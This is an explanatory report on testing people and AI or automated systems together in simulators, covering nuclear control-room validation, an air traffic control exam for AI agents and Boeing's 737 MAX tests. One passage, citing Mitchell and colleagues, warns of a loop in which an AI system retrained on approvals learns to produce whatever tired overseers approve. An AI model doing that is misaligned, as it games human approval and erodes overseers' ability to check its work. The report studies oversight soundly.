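# Testing how people and AI systems work together: simulation in safety-critical autonomous systems

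## Why people and AI systems are tested together in simulators

A person and a computer now share control of many dangerous machines. A driver-assistance system steers a car while the driver watches the road. An autopilot holds an aircraft on course, and the pilots take over if it disconnects. In a chemical plant, software keeps temperatures and pressures near their targets, and control-room staff step in when an alarm sounds. In a human-in-the-loop test, a real person works with the machine in a real-time simulation while testers watch how the two handle ordinary work and faults.

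The AI system in such a test is the machine that works with a person, whether it learned its behaviour from data or follows rules that engineers wrote. A simpler controller that neither learns nor plans, such as a classic autopilot, counts as conventional automation. The operator is the person who drives, flies, supervises or can take over, and a participant is someone who plays the operator in a test.

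### The operator's roles

The job that a design leaves to the person determines what a test has to measure. Often that job is supervisory control, which the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) describes as setting the overall goals, monitoring operations, and intervening when they go wrong. A fallback operator has a nominally lighter duty and may attend to other things until the AI system issues a takeover request, a signal to resume control. Under shared control, the person and the AI system act on the same controls at the same time, for instance when a car steers while feeding forces back through the wheel to the driver's hands. A remote helper works from another location and advises or drives a vehicle that has met something it cannot resolve.

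For cars, the engineering society SAE International publishes a scale of driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5, which defines who must watch the road. In the SAE International (2021) chart, the driver must supervise constantly at every level up to Level 2, even when the car both steers and brakes. At Level 3 the driver no longer has to supervise, but "when the feature requests, you must drive". At Levels 4 and 5 the AI system will not require anyone to take over. An earlier edition of the standard, from SAE International (2016), has a Level 3 system keep driving for "at least several seconds" after its request, which is too vague for something so important. That edition also allows for remote drivers at Levels 4 and 5. The scale classifies roles but doesn't set a safety standard, so a car can fit the description of Level 3 and still be dangerous.

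Control rooms have their own versions of these roles. Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, in *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures*, describe two arrangements that railway operators are exploring for handling timetable disruptions. In one, the AI system detects the problem, reschedules the trains and carries out the new plan, while supervisors review its performance and adjust its settings. In the other, the dispatcher and the AI system both propose solutions and check each other's. AI tools in air traffic control have a more limited role. They point out possible conflicts between aircraft, and the controller decides what to do, as Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) note in *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*.

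### Bainbridge's argument

Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) is the classic account of how automation affects operators. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote about conventional automation in process plants, with some examples from flight decks.

Bainbridge begins with a designer who thinks operators are unreliable and wants to remove them from the system. The designer automates everything he or she knows how to automate, which leaves the operator with an arbitrary collection of tasks that nobody could work out how to program. These usually include monitoring the automatic controller and taking over when it fails, and automation makes people worse at both.

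An experienced operator can move a plant to a new setting with few adjustments, and the output goes smoothly to its target. A novice overshoots, and the output swings back and forth. Physical skills fade without practice, so an expert who has spent years monitoring an automatic controller may have become a novice again, and will discover this when something is wrong with the plant and the job takes more skill than usual. Knowledge of how the plant behaves fades too, since people recall best what they use often. Operators also need to know what the process is doing right now. Those who ran plants by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes early to learn this, but an operator who must respond quickly to an alarm doesn't have that time.

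Monitoring an automated system is no easier. Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happened. Designers therefore add alarms, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm system fails. Requiring operators to keep a log helps little, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. An automatic controller can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it, so that the readings look normal until the fault is beyond control. Bainbridge calls checking the computer's decisions as it makes them "an impossible task" for a person, because the plant uses a computer precisely so that decisions can be made faster and take more factors into account than a person could manage.

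The final irony is that the most successful automation may need the greatest investment in training people, because operators get little practice on the job when a system rarely needs their help.

Bainbridge reports no new experiment. The claims about skill and attention rest on older studies, and some of the other evidence is anecdotal, such as the account of a plant whose operators switched to manual control on the night shift unless management was there to stop them. The half-hour limit on attention comes from displays on which very little happens, so it may not apply to a crowded motorway. Still, the core argument depends only on the premise that people lose skills they do not use and the observation that automation takes away the easy occasions for using them.

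### Out of the loop

Engineers and psychologists call an operator in this condition "out of the loop". The loop is the cycle of sensing and responding that keeps a machine on course. The phrase appears in a 1972 aviation patent, and people used it loosely for decades before a working group of researchers and carmakers tried to define it for driving. *The “Out-of-the-Loop” concept in automated driving* (Merat, Seppelt and colleagues, 2018) defines drivers as in the loop when they control the car and monitor the situation, on the loop when they monitor without controlling, and out of the loop when they do not monitor, even if they are steering. Someone who daydreams while driving an ordinary car is therefore out of the loop.

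Monitoring requires situation awareness as well as watching the road. The driver has to understand what is nearby, what it means and what it will do next. A Level 2 car depends on the driver to keep monitoring, while a Level 3 car is designed to let the driver stop. The Level 3 driver may then have to take over within seconds.

The evidence that this does harm is fairly good for aviation. Merat and colleagues describe experiments from the 1970s and 1980s in which pilots who had handed control to conventional automation were slower to notice a change in how the controls responded, and recovered less well, than pilots who had kept flying by hand. *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (Endsley, 2023) cites a review that found 26 accidents at major airlines between 1972 and 2013 in which pilots had serious trouble understanding the automation and working with it. That count shows that the problem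 kills people, but not whether automation makes flying more dangerous overall, because it leaves out the accidents that automation prevented.

The evidence for cars was weaker when the working group met. Merat and colleagues wrote that people commonly suggest a link between more automation and poorer intervention by drivers, "but currently without concrete evidence". They wanted the aviation findings checked on real roads.

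### From conventional automation to AI systems

Most of this evidence concerns machines that do not learn, but it is still relevant to AI systems because Bainbridge's argument is about the person's job, which has not changed. Endsley argues that as long as somebody must watch a machine and correct it, the old problems remain, however the machine's behaviour is produced. Building a better AI system does not solve them either, because of what Endsley calls the "automation conundrum": the more reliable the automation is, the less likely its operators are to know what is going on and to be able to take over.

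Machine learning adds difficulties of its own. Older decision aids often performed badly, but the National Academies point out that they performed consistently, so an operator could in principle learn where they went wrong. A learned system has no rules for the operator to read, and its developers may not know which features of a scene it responds to. An update can also change the system, leaving the operator with outdated knowledge of what it can do. The older studies may therefore overestimate how well people work with learned systems, because they tested people with machines whose limits were easier to learn.

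In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply Bainbridge's irony to current software agents, whose users get so many approval requests that they stop paying attention to what they approve. This is a position paper, and some of its evidence comes from users' own reports. One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes a series of actions that the user is supposed to authorise as the plan unfolds. Cars and aircraft are even harder to supervise in one respect, because they keep moving while the operator thinks.

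### Why separate tests do not settle the matter

Suppose that engineers test an AI system by itself and find that it misses one hazard in 1,000. They then test attentive drivers by themselves and find that they miss one in 100. (The figures are invented.) Multiplying the two suggests that the pair will miss one hazard in 100,000. But the sum that matters is

P(both miss) = P(AI system misses) × P(driver misses, given that the AI system has missed)

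and the drivers' solo test did not measure the last term. If months of smooth driving have taught the driver to look elsewhere half the time, the pair misses about one hazard in 2,000, which is fifty times worse, and neither solo result has moved. The same thing happens if hazards that are hard for one partner are hard for the other, as when fog defeats both the cameras and the driver's eyes. The National Academies put the general point in a phrase: team performance is "not decomposable to, or an aggregation of, individual performances".

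People change their behaviour in different ways when they work with a machine. In a study of Tesla drivers that Endsley cites, 45% reported that they had become more complacent with the car's Autopilot, while 46% believed that it had improved their awareness of the situation. These are self-reports, but they suggest that drivers may not notice when their attention slips. People can also compensate by watching more closely where they know the machine is weak. Sometimes a machine adds work. Bainbridge mentions a study of conventional computer aiding in which results got worse with the aid, because the operators still made every decision and then had to check the computer too. In other experiments, people did better by hand when they had a single thing to control and better with an autopilot in a busier cockpit simulator, a difference that testing the autopilot alone could not have revealed.

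The AI system also responds to the person. A self-driving car's motion planner, the software that chooses its path, bases each move on what nearby people do, and they react to the car in turn. Recorded traffic does not react, so *CommonRoad-Game* (2026) puts live human drivers into the simulation with the planner. These drivers are other road users rather than operators, but the same difficulty arises with operators. Computer models cannot easily replace the live drivers. According to the survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), a model that reproduces recorded driving may still behave implausibly once the situation departs from the recording. Over longer periods, the AI system itself may change if its developers retrain it on operators' approvals. Mitchell and colleagues warn of, but have not measured, a loop in which tired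 people approve carelessly and the system learns to produce whatever they approve.

Testing people and AI systems together is part of validation, the gathering of evidence that a system is safe in its intended use. Verification is the narrower task of checking that the system meets its specification. For example, a specification might require a car to issue a takeover request ten seconds before a lane closes. Engineers verify the system by confirming that the request comes on time. To validate it, they must find out whether drivers who have been reading their messages can get the car under control in those ten seconds.

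A system can perform well in controlled tests and still fail in use. The National Academies describe a deep-learning system for detecting diabetic eye disease that was about as accurate as human specialists under controlled conditions but proved unusable in clinics in Thailand, for reasons discovered only there. Human oversight also needs to be validated. In drug development, *VITAL* (2026) treats human review as another safeguard whose timing and failures must be tested directly, because the reviewer may be overworked or may see the case at the wrong moment.

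### Reasons to simulate

To validate how a person and an AI system work together, testers need the system to fail while the person is using it. It would be unethical to switch off the steering of a real car at motorway speed with an unsuspecting driver inside. Testers can do this in a simulator and let the scenario continue until the car crashes.

Outside a simulator, testers would wait a long time for the failure they want to study. It would then happen once, to one driver, in conditions they had not chosen. A simulator lets testers decide when the rare event occurs without the participant expecting it. Bainbridge recommended simulators for training on the same grounds, but warned that people cannot simulate faults they have not thought of. This limit also applies to testing.

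Simulators also let researchers repeat the same traffic situation, which they cannot do in real traffic. In the driving simulator *InterSim* (2026), a human driver and an automated one connect to the software at the same point, so researchers can compare them in the same traffic at the same virtual junction. Carvell and colleagues used replay in a test where air traffic control instructors served as judges rather than operators. At least seven instructors independently scored each of 19 half-hour simulator runs, some by human trainees and some by AI agents, which let the researchers check how far the instructors agreed.

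The last reason is cost. The US Department of Defense, in *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), wants developers to test human-machine teaming early because redesign is expensive later. The National Academies call for tests with users before each software update, especially if it changes what users see or how the system behaves, and few developers could afford a road trial every time. But a cheap simulator doesn't suit every purpose. Bainbridge thought a very primitive one was adequate for teaching the basic behaviour of a plant, but that people could learn fast, accurate reactions only on a high-fidelity simulator.

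The National Academies consider simulation the natural setting for basic research, but want testing to move towards the real world as the questions become more practical. They write that a testbed without real-world uncertainty "will necessarily miss a critical element of research".

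## What a human-in-the-loop test is and how it is run

Human-in-the-loop simulators run in real time with a live person inside the simulated world. *Simulation for All* (Azimi and Tavakoli, 2025) contrasts them with system-level traffic simulators, which have no live participants. System-level simulators compute how vehicles flow through a whole road network and can run much faster than real time.

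The term "human-in-the-loop test" does not specify the person's role. In the tests most relevant to this report, the participant acts as the operator and works with the AI system being tested. Only this kind of test produces evidence about how the two work together.

The participant may instead play somebody else in the scene. In *CommonRoad-Game*, the participant uses a gaming wheel and pedals to drive a car that shares the road with the motion planner's car. The software regularly sends the planner the human-driven car's position and a short forecast, which assumes the driver will hold the same speed and steering angle. A driver who cuts in sharply breaks that forecast, so the developers can see how the planner responds. The planner takes a varying amount of time to compute each new path, and the driver's view would freeze if the simulation waited for it. To keep the simulation in real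 time, the developers run the planner in a separate thread, a part of the program that works in parallel, while the simulation continues with the latest finished plan. They can also save a drive and reuse it as a scenario, although the recorded car will no longer react to the planner.

Experts can also judge what the AI system does in a simulation without taking part in it, as air traffic control instructors did in the tests by Carvell and colleagues.

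### Tests with similar names

In hardware-in-the-loop simulation, engineers connect a real component to a simulated machine. A brake controller, for example, receives the signals it would get in a moving car, and a computer works out how the car would respond to the controller's commands. The test doesn't need a human participant. A vehicle-in-the-loop test does the same with a whole car, which drives on an empty track or on rollers while a computer simulates the traffic. It can also be a human-in-the-loop test if a participant sits in the driving seat.

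In a Wizard-of-Oz test of an automated car, the participant believes that the car is driving itself, but a hidden member of the test staff is driving it. Hock, Kraus and colleagues mention this method in *How to Design Valid Simulator Studies for Investigating User Experience* as one way to study automated cars that engineers cannot yet build. It is useful for finding out how people respond to a car they believe is automated. But a human driver does not make the mistakes that software makes, so the test cannot show how people cope with the failures of a particular AI system.

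### A protocol from nuclear power

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sets out a full protocol for testing operators and machines together in NUREG-0711, the guide its staff use to review the human factors of reactor designs. The company seeking approval runs the tests, and NRC staff check its plans and may watch. The company first verifies that the control room has every display and control operators need for their tasks, and that these displays and controls follow the company's design guidelines. After it fixes any significant problems, crews of operators run a simulated plant through normal operations and accidents. The NRC calls this stage integrated system validation because it tests equipment, software, procedures and people together.

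Revision 3 of NUREG-0711 dates from 2012 and is still in use. O'Hara, Fleger and colleagues (2026) cite it as the document that contains the NRC's detailed review procedures.

NuScale Power, an American reactor company, went through the process with a highly automated plant. In its design, six licensed operators run 12 small reactors from one control room. Tovar and Bowman (2020), in *Operating Crew Performance with Advanced Technologies*, calculate that the usual staffing rules would require 30 operators in six control rooms. Both managed plant operations at NuScale, so they had an interest in the comparison. To keep the workload manageable, the company automated more than existing American plants do. This automation is conventional. It runs set sequences and can pause, stop or alert the operators if a reading reaches a limit. The NRC's *Human Factors Engineering*, a chapter of the agency's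 review of the design, covers the validation tests NuScale ran in the summer of 2018.

### From hazards to scenarios

Testers start with an analysis of how the plant could be damaged and what people must do to prevent it. For a reactor, this is a probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates how likely each chain of failures is to damage the core. The tests must include every human action identified as important in the assessment, as well as situations in which operators must monitor an automatic system important to safety. NuScale's assessment identified only two such actions, both for accidents more extreme than those the plant must be designed to withstand. In the accidents it must withstand, the reactors reach a safe state and stay there for at least 72 hours without any action by the operators.

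The NRC wants the company to design some scenarios to provoke mistakes, so that testers can see whether the crew recovers. The company should not fill its list with scenarios that crews will probably handle well, that are easy to run, or that follow textbook accidents.

The company then writes a script for each scenario. The script gives the state of the plant at the start, the number of operators on shift, the failures and what triggers them (such as a set time or a certain pressure), and the condition that ends the run. It also contains answers for the test staff who play the people the operators talk to by telephone. Without a script, one crew might get a hint that another did not, and the testers could not compare the two crews.

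### The simulator

Fidelity is the degree to which a simulator reproduces real conditions, from picture and sound to the mental demands of the task. Azimi and Tavakoli describe driving simulators that range from simple desktop models to realistic cockpits on moving platforms. The NRC wants control-room simulators to have high fidelity throughout. The simulator must include displays and controls that no scenario requires, since their presence can affect how operators use the ones next to them. Information must also reach the screens with the same delays as in the plant.

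No NuScale plant had been built, so the company's simulator had to match the engineering design instead. The simulator room also had two structural columns that could block an operator's view of the displays. The NRC staff accepted the columns because they made the crews' job harder than it would be in the real control room. Even in a faithful simulator, people may not behave as they would in reality, so showing that they do requires separate evidence.

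Driving simulators also make people ill. According to Hock and colleagues, 80 to 90% of participants report some symptoms, and 5 to 30% feel too sick to finish. Automated driving may make this worse, because people who are not steering find it harder to anticipate how the car will move. The participants who drop out are unlikely to be a random sample, so the results may come from people who are unusually resistant to sickness. Testers also have to be careful how they warn participants, because people who expect to feel sick are more likely to.

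### Participants, briefing and training

The NRC wants participants who resemble the people who will run the plant, normally licensed operators rather than trainers or engineers. It rules out members of the design organisation, people who took part in earlier evaluations and crews picked for their skill. NuScale's participants included nine people who had held licences at commercial plants, eight who had worked at commercial plants without a licence or at naval ones, and five engineering graduates with no operating experience. One participant was a NuScale employee and another had taken part in an earlier test of staffing levels. The NRC staff judged that neither would bias the results much.

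These people then trained for nineteen weeks, nine in the classroom and ten in the simulator, and had to pass examinations before they could join a crew. Under the NRC's rule, training should continue until performance stops improving from one trial to the next, but should not include practice on the test scenarios. A separate crew tries out the whole procedure first so that the testers can find its faults before the actual test.

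In driving studies, by contrast, few participants have any experience of automated cars. Hock and colleagues point out that a study usually captures their first reaction, which may be unlike the behaviour of someone who uses the car every day. Many researchers also recruit at their own laboratories and end up with a sample of students. The advertisement can distort the results too, because someone who signed up to try a self-driving car may be unwilling to switch the automation off, which would spoil a study of how long people choose to use it.

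Because participants get so little training, the briefing matters a great deal. If testers mention that the car has radar, some participants will assume it copes well with fog and others will not. Hock and colleagues therefore recommend telling participants what the car can and cannot do, but not how it works. They also advise against presenting the system as flawless if the study measures trust. Whether to show participants a failure beforehand is harder to decide, because it may change their trust even if they know the testers staged it.

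Bainbridge described an operator who has watched a reliable machine for years and lost the skill to take over from it. Neither kind of preparation produces such an operator. NuScale's crews had just finished ten weeks of intensive practice, and new users of an automated car have had no time to grow complacent. The NRC asks for scenarios in which a quiet period ends in a sudden rush of signals, but a quiet period in a simulator is not equivalent to years of uneventful shifts.

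### The critical event

Most scenarios centre on a fault or a situation that the AI system cannot handle. Hock and colleagues distinguish a system boundary from a malfunction. A car that can drive itself only on motorways reaches a boundary when it leaves the motorway, which it can detect reliably and respond to by issuing a takeover request. A malfunction, such as a failing sensor, is unpredictable. Researchers have to brief the driver on what to do in either case without revealing which will happen or when.

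NuScale's scenarios included scripted failures of the automation. The NRC staff watched some of them and concluded that the displays let operators tell whether the automation was working properly. This is the review's most direct evidence on how operators and automation work together, but it rests on observers' judgement rather than a measured detection rate.

People who know they are in a test also behave differently. The NRC warns that participants may try to excel because they are being watched, or may work out what the testers hope to find and supply it. Test staff can give away information through small cues, and may judge a crew leniently because they want the design to pass. The NRC recommends standard instructions, training for test staff and a varied order of scenarios, so that the easy one does not always come first. Even with these measures, participants will expect that something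 is probably about to go wrong.

### What testers measure

The outcome is the simplest measure. In a reactor test it may be whether temperatures and pressures stayed within limits, and in a driving test whether the car crashed. Testers also record behaviour, including which tasks people carried out, how accurately and how fast. An error of omission is a failure to do something necessary, while an error of commission is a wrong action. Crews can make either kind and still have a good outcome, because the plant could tolerate the error or a colleague stepped in.

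Other measures concern the person's state of mind. NuScale used the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire in which people rate how demanding a task was. To measure situation awareness, it asked operators about the state of the plant and had experts observe them. Azimi and Tavakoli recommend eye tracking, heart rate and skin conductance, which can indicate attention and stress during the scenario. These signals are easy to over-interpret, since a person can look straight at a warning without taking it in. The NRC therefore wants several measures of the same thing. If a questionnaire suggests that the crew understood the situation but the observers disagree, the company has to find out why.

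A measure should also disturb the participant as little as possible. Asking a driver what is behind the car may prompt them to look in the mirror when they otherwise would not have.

### Deciding whether the design passes

The company must say in advance which measures the design can fail on and which only help explain what happened. It must also set and justify a limit for every measure. The limit can come from an engineering calculation, the performance of one or more existing systems, or expert judgement.

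NuScale required crews to complete any task that directly limited core damage or a large release of radiation within 75% of the time available. In every trial, the crews completed the two tasks of this kind in no more than 28% of the time available. If a crew had missed a pass/fail limit, NuScale would have had to resolve the problem before the NRC accepted the design. Workload and situation awareness scores were not pass/fail criteria. If a score crossed its threshold, the testers interviewed the operators to find out what had made the task difficult.

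The crews passed comfortably, but NuScale had departed from the protocol in one respect. It used some of its designers as observers, whereas the NRC wants a validation team whose members have never worked on the design. NuScale argued that people who know what a design is meant to achieve can recognise where it falls short. The NRC staff accepted this, partly because the pass/fail limits were objective and two observers were independent. The argument has some merit, although the designers have the most to lose from a bad result.

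The staff also doubted that two crews per scenario, the minimum in NuScale's plan, were enough. They accepted the number because the plant tolerates human error. Operators don't have to act in the accidents that it must withstand, and its protection system overrides a wrong command once a reading reaches a safety limit. The crews made several errors, none of which affected safety. The staff saw no errors of commission, but acknowledged that such a small sample was unlikely to produce any. Much of the case for safety therefore rested on the reactors' engineering rather than the crews' performance. The same argument does not apply to a Level 3 car if its driver has only seconds to respond.

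The protocol may not suit the next generation of reactors as well. The NRC wrote NUREG-0711 for large water-cooled plants, but some of the new reactors may run fully autonomously, with few operators on site or no traditional control room. The NRC's *Development of Scalable Human Factors Engineering Review Plans* (2026) gives staff a method for adapting the review to each new design. The NRC reviewed NuScale's later design, the US460, before the control room design was complete, so the staff had to assess the process for designing it.

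### Project Bluebird's air traffic control exam

A pass rule is harder to write for air traffic control, because a controller can do the job badly for a long time before anything goes wrong. Project Bluebird dealt with this by using an exam meant for people. The project is a partnership between the British air traffic control company NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter.

New controllers at NATS take a five-month basic course that follows the UK regulator's requirements. They work through about 30 practice exercises on a simulator, set in a fictional airspace called Medway, and then sit exam exercises they have not seen. Carvell and colleagues rebuilt both sets of exercises in their own simulator. Developers could run their AI agents on the practice exercises as often as they liked but could not see the exam exercises.

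The exam tested two agents, Hawk and Falcon. Hawk follows a decision tree of rules that its developers based on expert interviews and training materials. Falcon plans a path for each aircraft and improves the plans with an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly varies them and keeps the better versions. Because Hawk is rule-based and Falcon uses optimisation, the results may not apply to systems that learn from data.

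Each agent controlled the traffic in three 30-minute exercises while an instructor watched. The instructor graded its safety, controlling, planning and coordination (which includes delivering aircraft to the next sector at the agreed height) as fully, mostly, partly or not achieved, and recorded the reasons. A certified assessor then read the three reports together and marked each competency satisfactory or unsatisfactory. The exam has no pass mark in points, and a candidate must be satisfactory in every competency. A small isolated error is unlikely to fail a candidate, but repeated errors or a flaw in technique may.

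Both agents failed the exam in January 2025. Falcon was satisfactory only in coordination, and Hawk was not satisfactory in any area. The assessor wrote that Hawk had missed agreed exit heights and did not always seem to consider the bigger picture. Hawk's developers then changed its rules so that it would detect conflicts earlier and move aircraft into position in advance. When Hawk retook the exam in August 2025, it was satisfactory in everything except safety. The exercises appear to have been the same three, and the developers had already read the assessor's comments on them, so the second result is weaker evidence than new exercises would have given. The NRC excludes participants from earlier evaluations to avoid this kind of advantage.

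### Why Hawk failed on safety

Controllers on the course must keep aircraft at least five nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. In the safety comments on Hawk, the assessor wrote that separation "was maintained throughout", but also listed "six examples of failures to ensure separation" and one unsafe clearance. A clearance is an instruction that permits an aircraft to do something, such as climb to a certain height.

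An example shows the difference between maintaining and ensuring separation. Suppose one aircraft needs to climb through the height at which another is about to cross its path. A controller who is maintaining separation could clear it all the way up, having calculated that the other aircraft will be gone by then. This will usually work, but if the pilot responds late or the wind changes, the two aircraft may come too close unless the controller steps in. A controller who ensures separation clears the aircraft only to 1,000 feet below the other one, and lets it continue climbing once they have passed. The two will stay apart even if the controller never gives another instruction.

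Hawk kept its traffic separated in the exercises, but some of its clearances were safe only if events went as expected. It would have scored perfectly on a test that counted only losses of separation. Ninety minutes without such a loss is weak evidence of safety, because losses should be very rare anyway. The instructors judged Hawk's technique instead, so they could learn something from every clearance.

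Carvell and colleagues want clearances to remain safe despite variations in weather and pilots' response times. These variations affect a machine's instructions as much as a person's, so the standard is relevant to Hawk too. Software can recalculate constantly and may correct a bad clearance sooner than a person would, but that doesn't help if the pilot is slow to respond. The safety margin would also help a human controller who had to take over from Hawk, since the aircraft would stay apart while the controller worked out what was going on.

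### How far to trust the grades

The verdict depends on the instructors' judgement. For the 19 runs that at least seven instructors scored, Carvell and colleagues report a mean Spearman's rho of 0.59 and a Kendall's W of 0.64. Spearman's rho compares the order in which two instructors rank the runs. It is 1 if they agree completely and 0 if their rankings are unrelated. Kendall's W measures agreement across the whole panel, from 0 to 1. The two figures are not independent evidence, because when *m* instructors rank the same runs without ties,

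mean rho = (*m*W − 1) / (*m* − 1)

For seven instructors, a W of 0.64 implies a mean rho of 0.58, almost exactly the reported value.

The researchers also shuffled the scores at random many times, and the shuffled scores agreed clearly less than the real ones. The agreement is therefore not due to chance, and it was about as consistent for the agents as for human trainees. Carvell and colleagues call it strong, but a mean correlation of 0.59 still allows considerable differences in how two instructors rank the same runs. The exam has some protection against this, because the assessor reads the written reasons and looks for a pattern across three runs. Six failures to ensure separation are also harder to attribute to one strict instructor than a single low grade.

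The researchers also had to check their simulator, because the exam exercises contain planned conflicts that could disappear if it flew an aircraft slightly differently from the college's simulator. They took the instructions that trainees had given in 46 recorded sessions at the college, fed them into their own simulator and compared the aircraft's paths. In each of the three exercises, the mean error was no more than 0.26 nautical miles horizontally and 37 feet vertically. Instructors had suggested limits of 2.5 nautical miles and 500 feet, half the separation standards, and between 92% and 100% of the aircraft stayed within them. The researchers inspected the rest by hand to make sure that no conflict had appeared or vanished. The new simulator reproduces the college's closely enough to make the exams comparable, but this check does not show that either simulator matches real traffic.

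### An exam for the agent alone

Human trainees are also assessed on two competencies that Carvell and colleagues left out. One is communication, which includes using the correct phrases on the radio and responding to pilots' requests. Hawk and Falcon instead sent their instructions to the simulator directly through software. The other is human factors, which includes a trainee's attitude to training and resilience after a mistake. The researchers say adapting this second competency for machines will be a critical part of future work.

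No human controller worked alongside either agent, so the exam tested whether an agent could do a trainee's job, not how well it would work with a person. The researchers see it as a foundation for human-machine teaming, which is reasonable, since a controller would need to know what a partner can be relied on to do. To test the team, they would have to put a controller in charge of a sector with Hawk, let Hawk issue one of its unsafe clearances, and see whether the controller noticed in time.

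## Choosing the situations to test

A controller working with Hawk might catch an unsafe clearance on a quiet afternoon and miss the same one during a thunderstorm. A test provides evidence only about the situations it includes, so testers have to choose the traffic, the weather, the fault and when the fault occurs. A hazard analysis like the one the NRC requires shows which human actions matter. Testers must still decide what the operator will see, hear and feel when the fault occurs. Boeing's tests of the 737 MAX airliner went wrong at this step.

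### The 737 MAX crashes

Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Less than five months later, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed shortly after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157. Both aircraft were Boeing 737 MAXs, and on both a faulty sensor had caused software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) to push the nose down. The US accident investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), examined how Boeing had assessed this hazard. Its report, *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), describes Boeing's simulator tests and the reasoning behind them.

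MCAS was conventional automation. The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and tended to push the nose up when the angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air) was already high. If the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted and the angle passed a threshold, MCAS moved the stabilizer, the adjustable horizontal surface at the tail, to bring the nose down. The pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS started again five seconds later.

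On the Lion Air flight, the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right. As well as triggering MCAS, the false reading set off the captain's stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, during takeoff, and made the captain's airspeed and altitude readings differ from the first officer's. Once the flaps were retracted, MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds. The crew corrected it, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The crew briefly extended the flaps. After they were retracted again, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes, and the crew did not fully correct the last few.

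The Ethiopian crew faced similar symptoms and did find the cutout switches, which disconnect the motor that moves the stabilizer. By then the stabilizer was holding the nose down, so they had to keep pulling on the column to stay level. The flight data suggest that the motor was reconnected about half a minute before impact. MCAS then pushed the nose down again.

### A fault without its symptoms

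Boeing had tested pilots' responses to an unwanted MCAS activation in an engineering simulator. The testers moved the simulated stabilizer as fast and as far as MCAS would have. The pilots could see the trim wheel turning, feel the column getting heavier and tell that the nose was dropping. But the testers did not simulate the false sensor reading, so the stick shaker stayed still and no alerts warned that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The NTSB found that Boeing's written safety assessment of the stabilizer controls left out these effects too.

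Boeing said it wanted to study the response to an MCAS activation regardless of the cause. This saves a lot of simulator time, because one test can stand for many faults, but it works only if all those faults look the same to the pilots. A bad angle-of-attack reading sets off several warnings at once, and the pilots have to work out which to deal with first. If testers falsify the reading at the sensor and let the simulator compute the consequences, the pilots get all the symptoms, including those nobody on the test team thought of. But the simulator must then model every system that uses the sensor.

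Boeing also brought four assumptions about pilots to the assessment, which it based on guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator:

- Pilots readily recognise an unwanted control movement and can counter it by moving the controls in the normal way, without a special procedure.
- Countering it does not take exceptional skill or strength.
- Pilots act immediately to relieve the extra force on the column.
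- Pilots follow the emergency procedures they memorised in training.

On this basis, Boeing rated an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major", meaning that it may reduce control or increase the crew's workload. The scale runs from "minor" through "major" and "hazardous" to "catastrophic", and the rating determines how much protection the design must have. A "major" rating did not require a second sensor as a check, so a single broken sensor could set MCAS off. When Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds in 2016, pilots evaluated it again in a motion simulator and the rating stayed the same.

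The NTSB concluded that Boeing's assumptions did not adequately account for the effect of multiple alerts on pilots. It asked the FAA to make manufacturers consider every alert that could accompany such a failure, and to develop methods for validating assumptions about how pilots respond. It also wanted cockpit systems that show pilots which problem to deal with first. A joint FAA and industry study had already found in 2002 that no method existed for estimating how likely people were to make errors with a particular design.

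The NTSB published these conclusions while both crash investigations were still under way, so its account of the flights was preliminary. The finding about the simulator tests is more certain because it is based on Boeing's own description of them.

The day before the Lion Air crash, different pilots flew the same aircraft with the same sensor fault and coped with all the missing alerts. The stick shaker ran for the whole flight. The captain noticed that the stabilizer kept moving, used the cutout switches and continued by hand to the destination. This shows that crews could survive the fault, and one could argue from it that the missing alerts made little difference. But the pilots countered the first activations with the switches on the control wheel and used the cutout switches only after several more. The NTSB found that their response did not match Boeing's assumptions either. A test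 with the full symptoms might have revealed this delay.

### The pilot who took more than ten seconds

Boeing already had evidence that some pilots would be slow to react. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes an email that a Boeing engineer sent to colleagues in November 2012 about simulator trials. In these trials, the stabilizer ran away during a wind-up turn, which the pilot progressively tightens. One test pilot, with help from a colleague, reacted in about four seconds. Another took more than ten and found the failure "catastrophic", because by then it was impossible to stop the aircraft from going too fast. The engineer asked whether Boeing should assume that some pilots would not recognise the problem in time.

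Boeing recorded four seconds as the typical reaction time and repeated the warning about slow reactions in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. The committee found no sign that anyone had told the FAA. The FAA's guidance assumed that pilots would deal with a runaway stabilizer within four seconds, but a joint review by several aviation authorities found no studies to support the FAA's figures for pilots' reaction times.

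The Democratic majority's staff wrote the committee's report, which is openly hostile to Boeing, but these details come from the company's emails and engineering documents. The trial does not directly contradict the "major" rating, because that rating applied to normal flight and a wind-up turn is more demanding. Two pilots are also far too few to estimate how often crews would be slow. But Boeing's assessment relied on pilots responding promptly, and one slow test pilot is enough to cast doubt on that, especially since a pilot assessing a hazard has more reason to expect trouble than an airline crew does.

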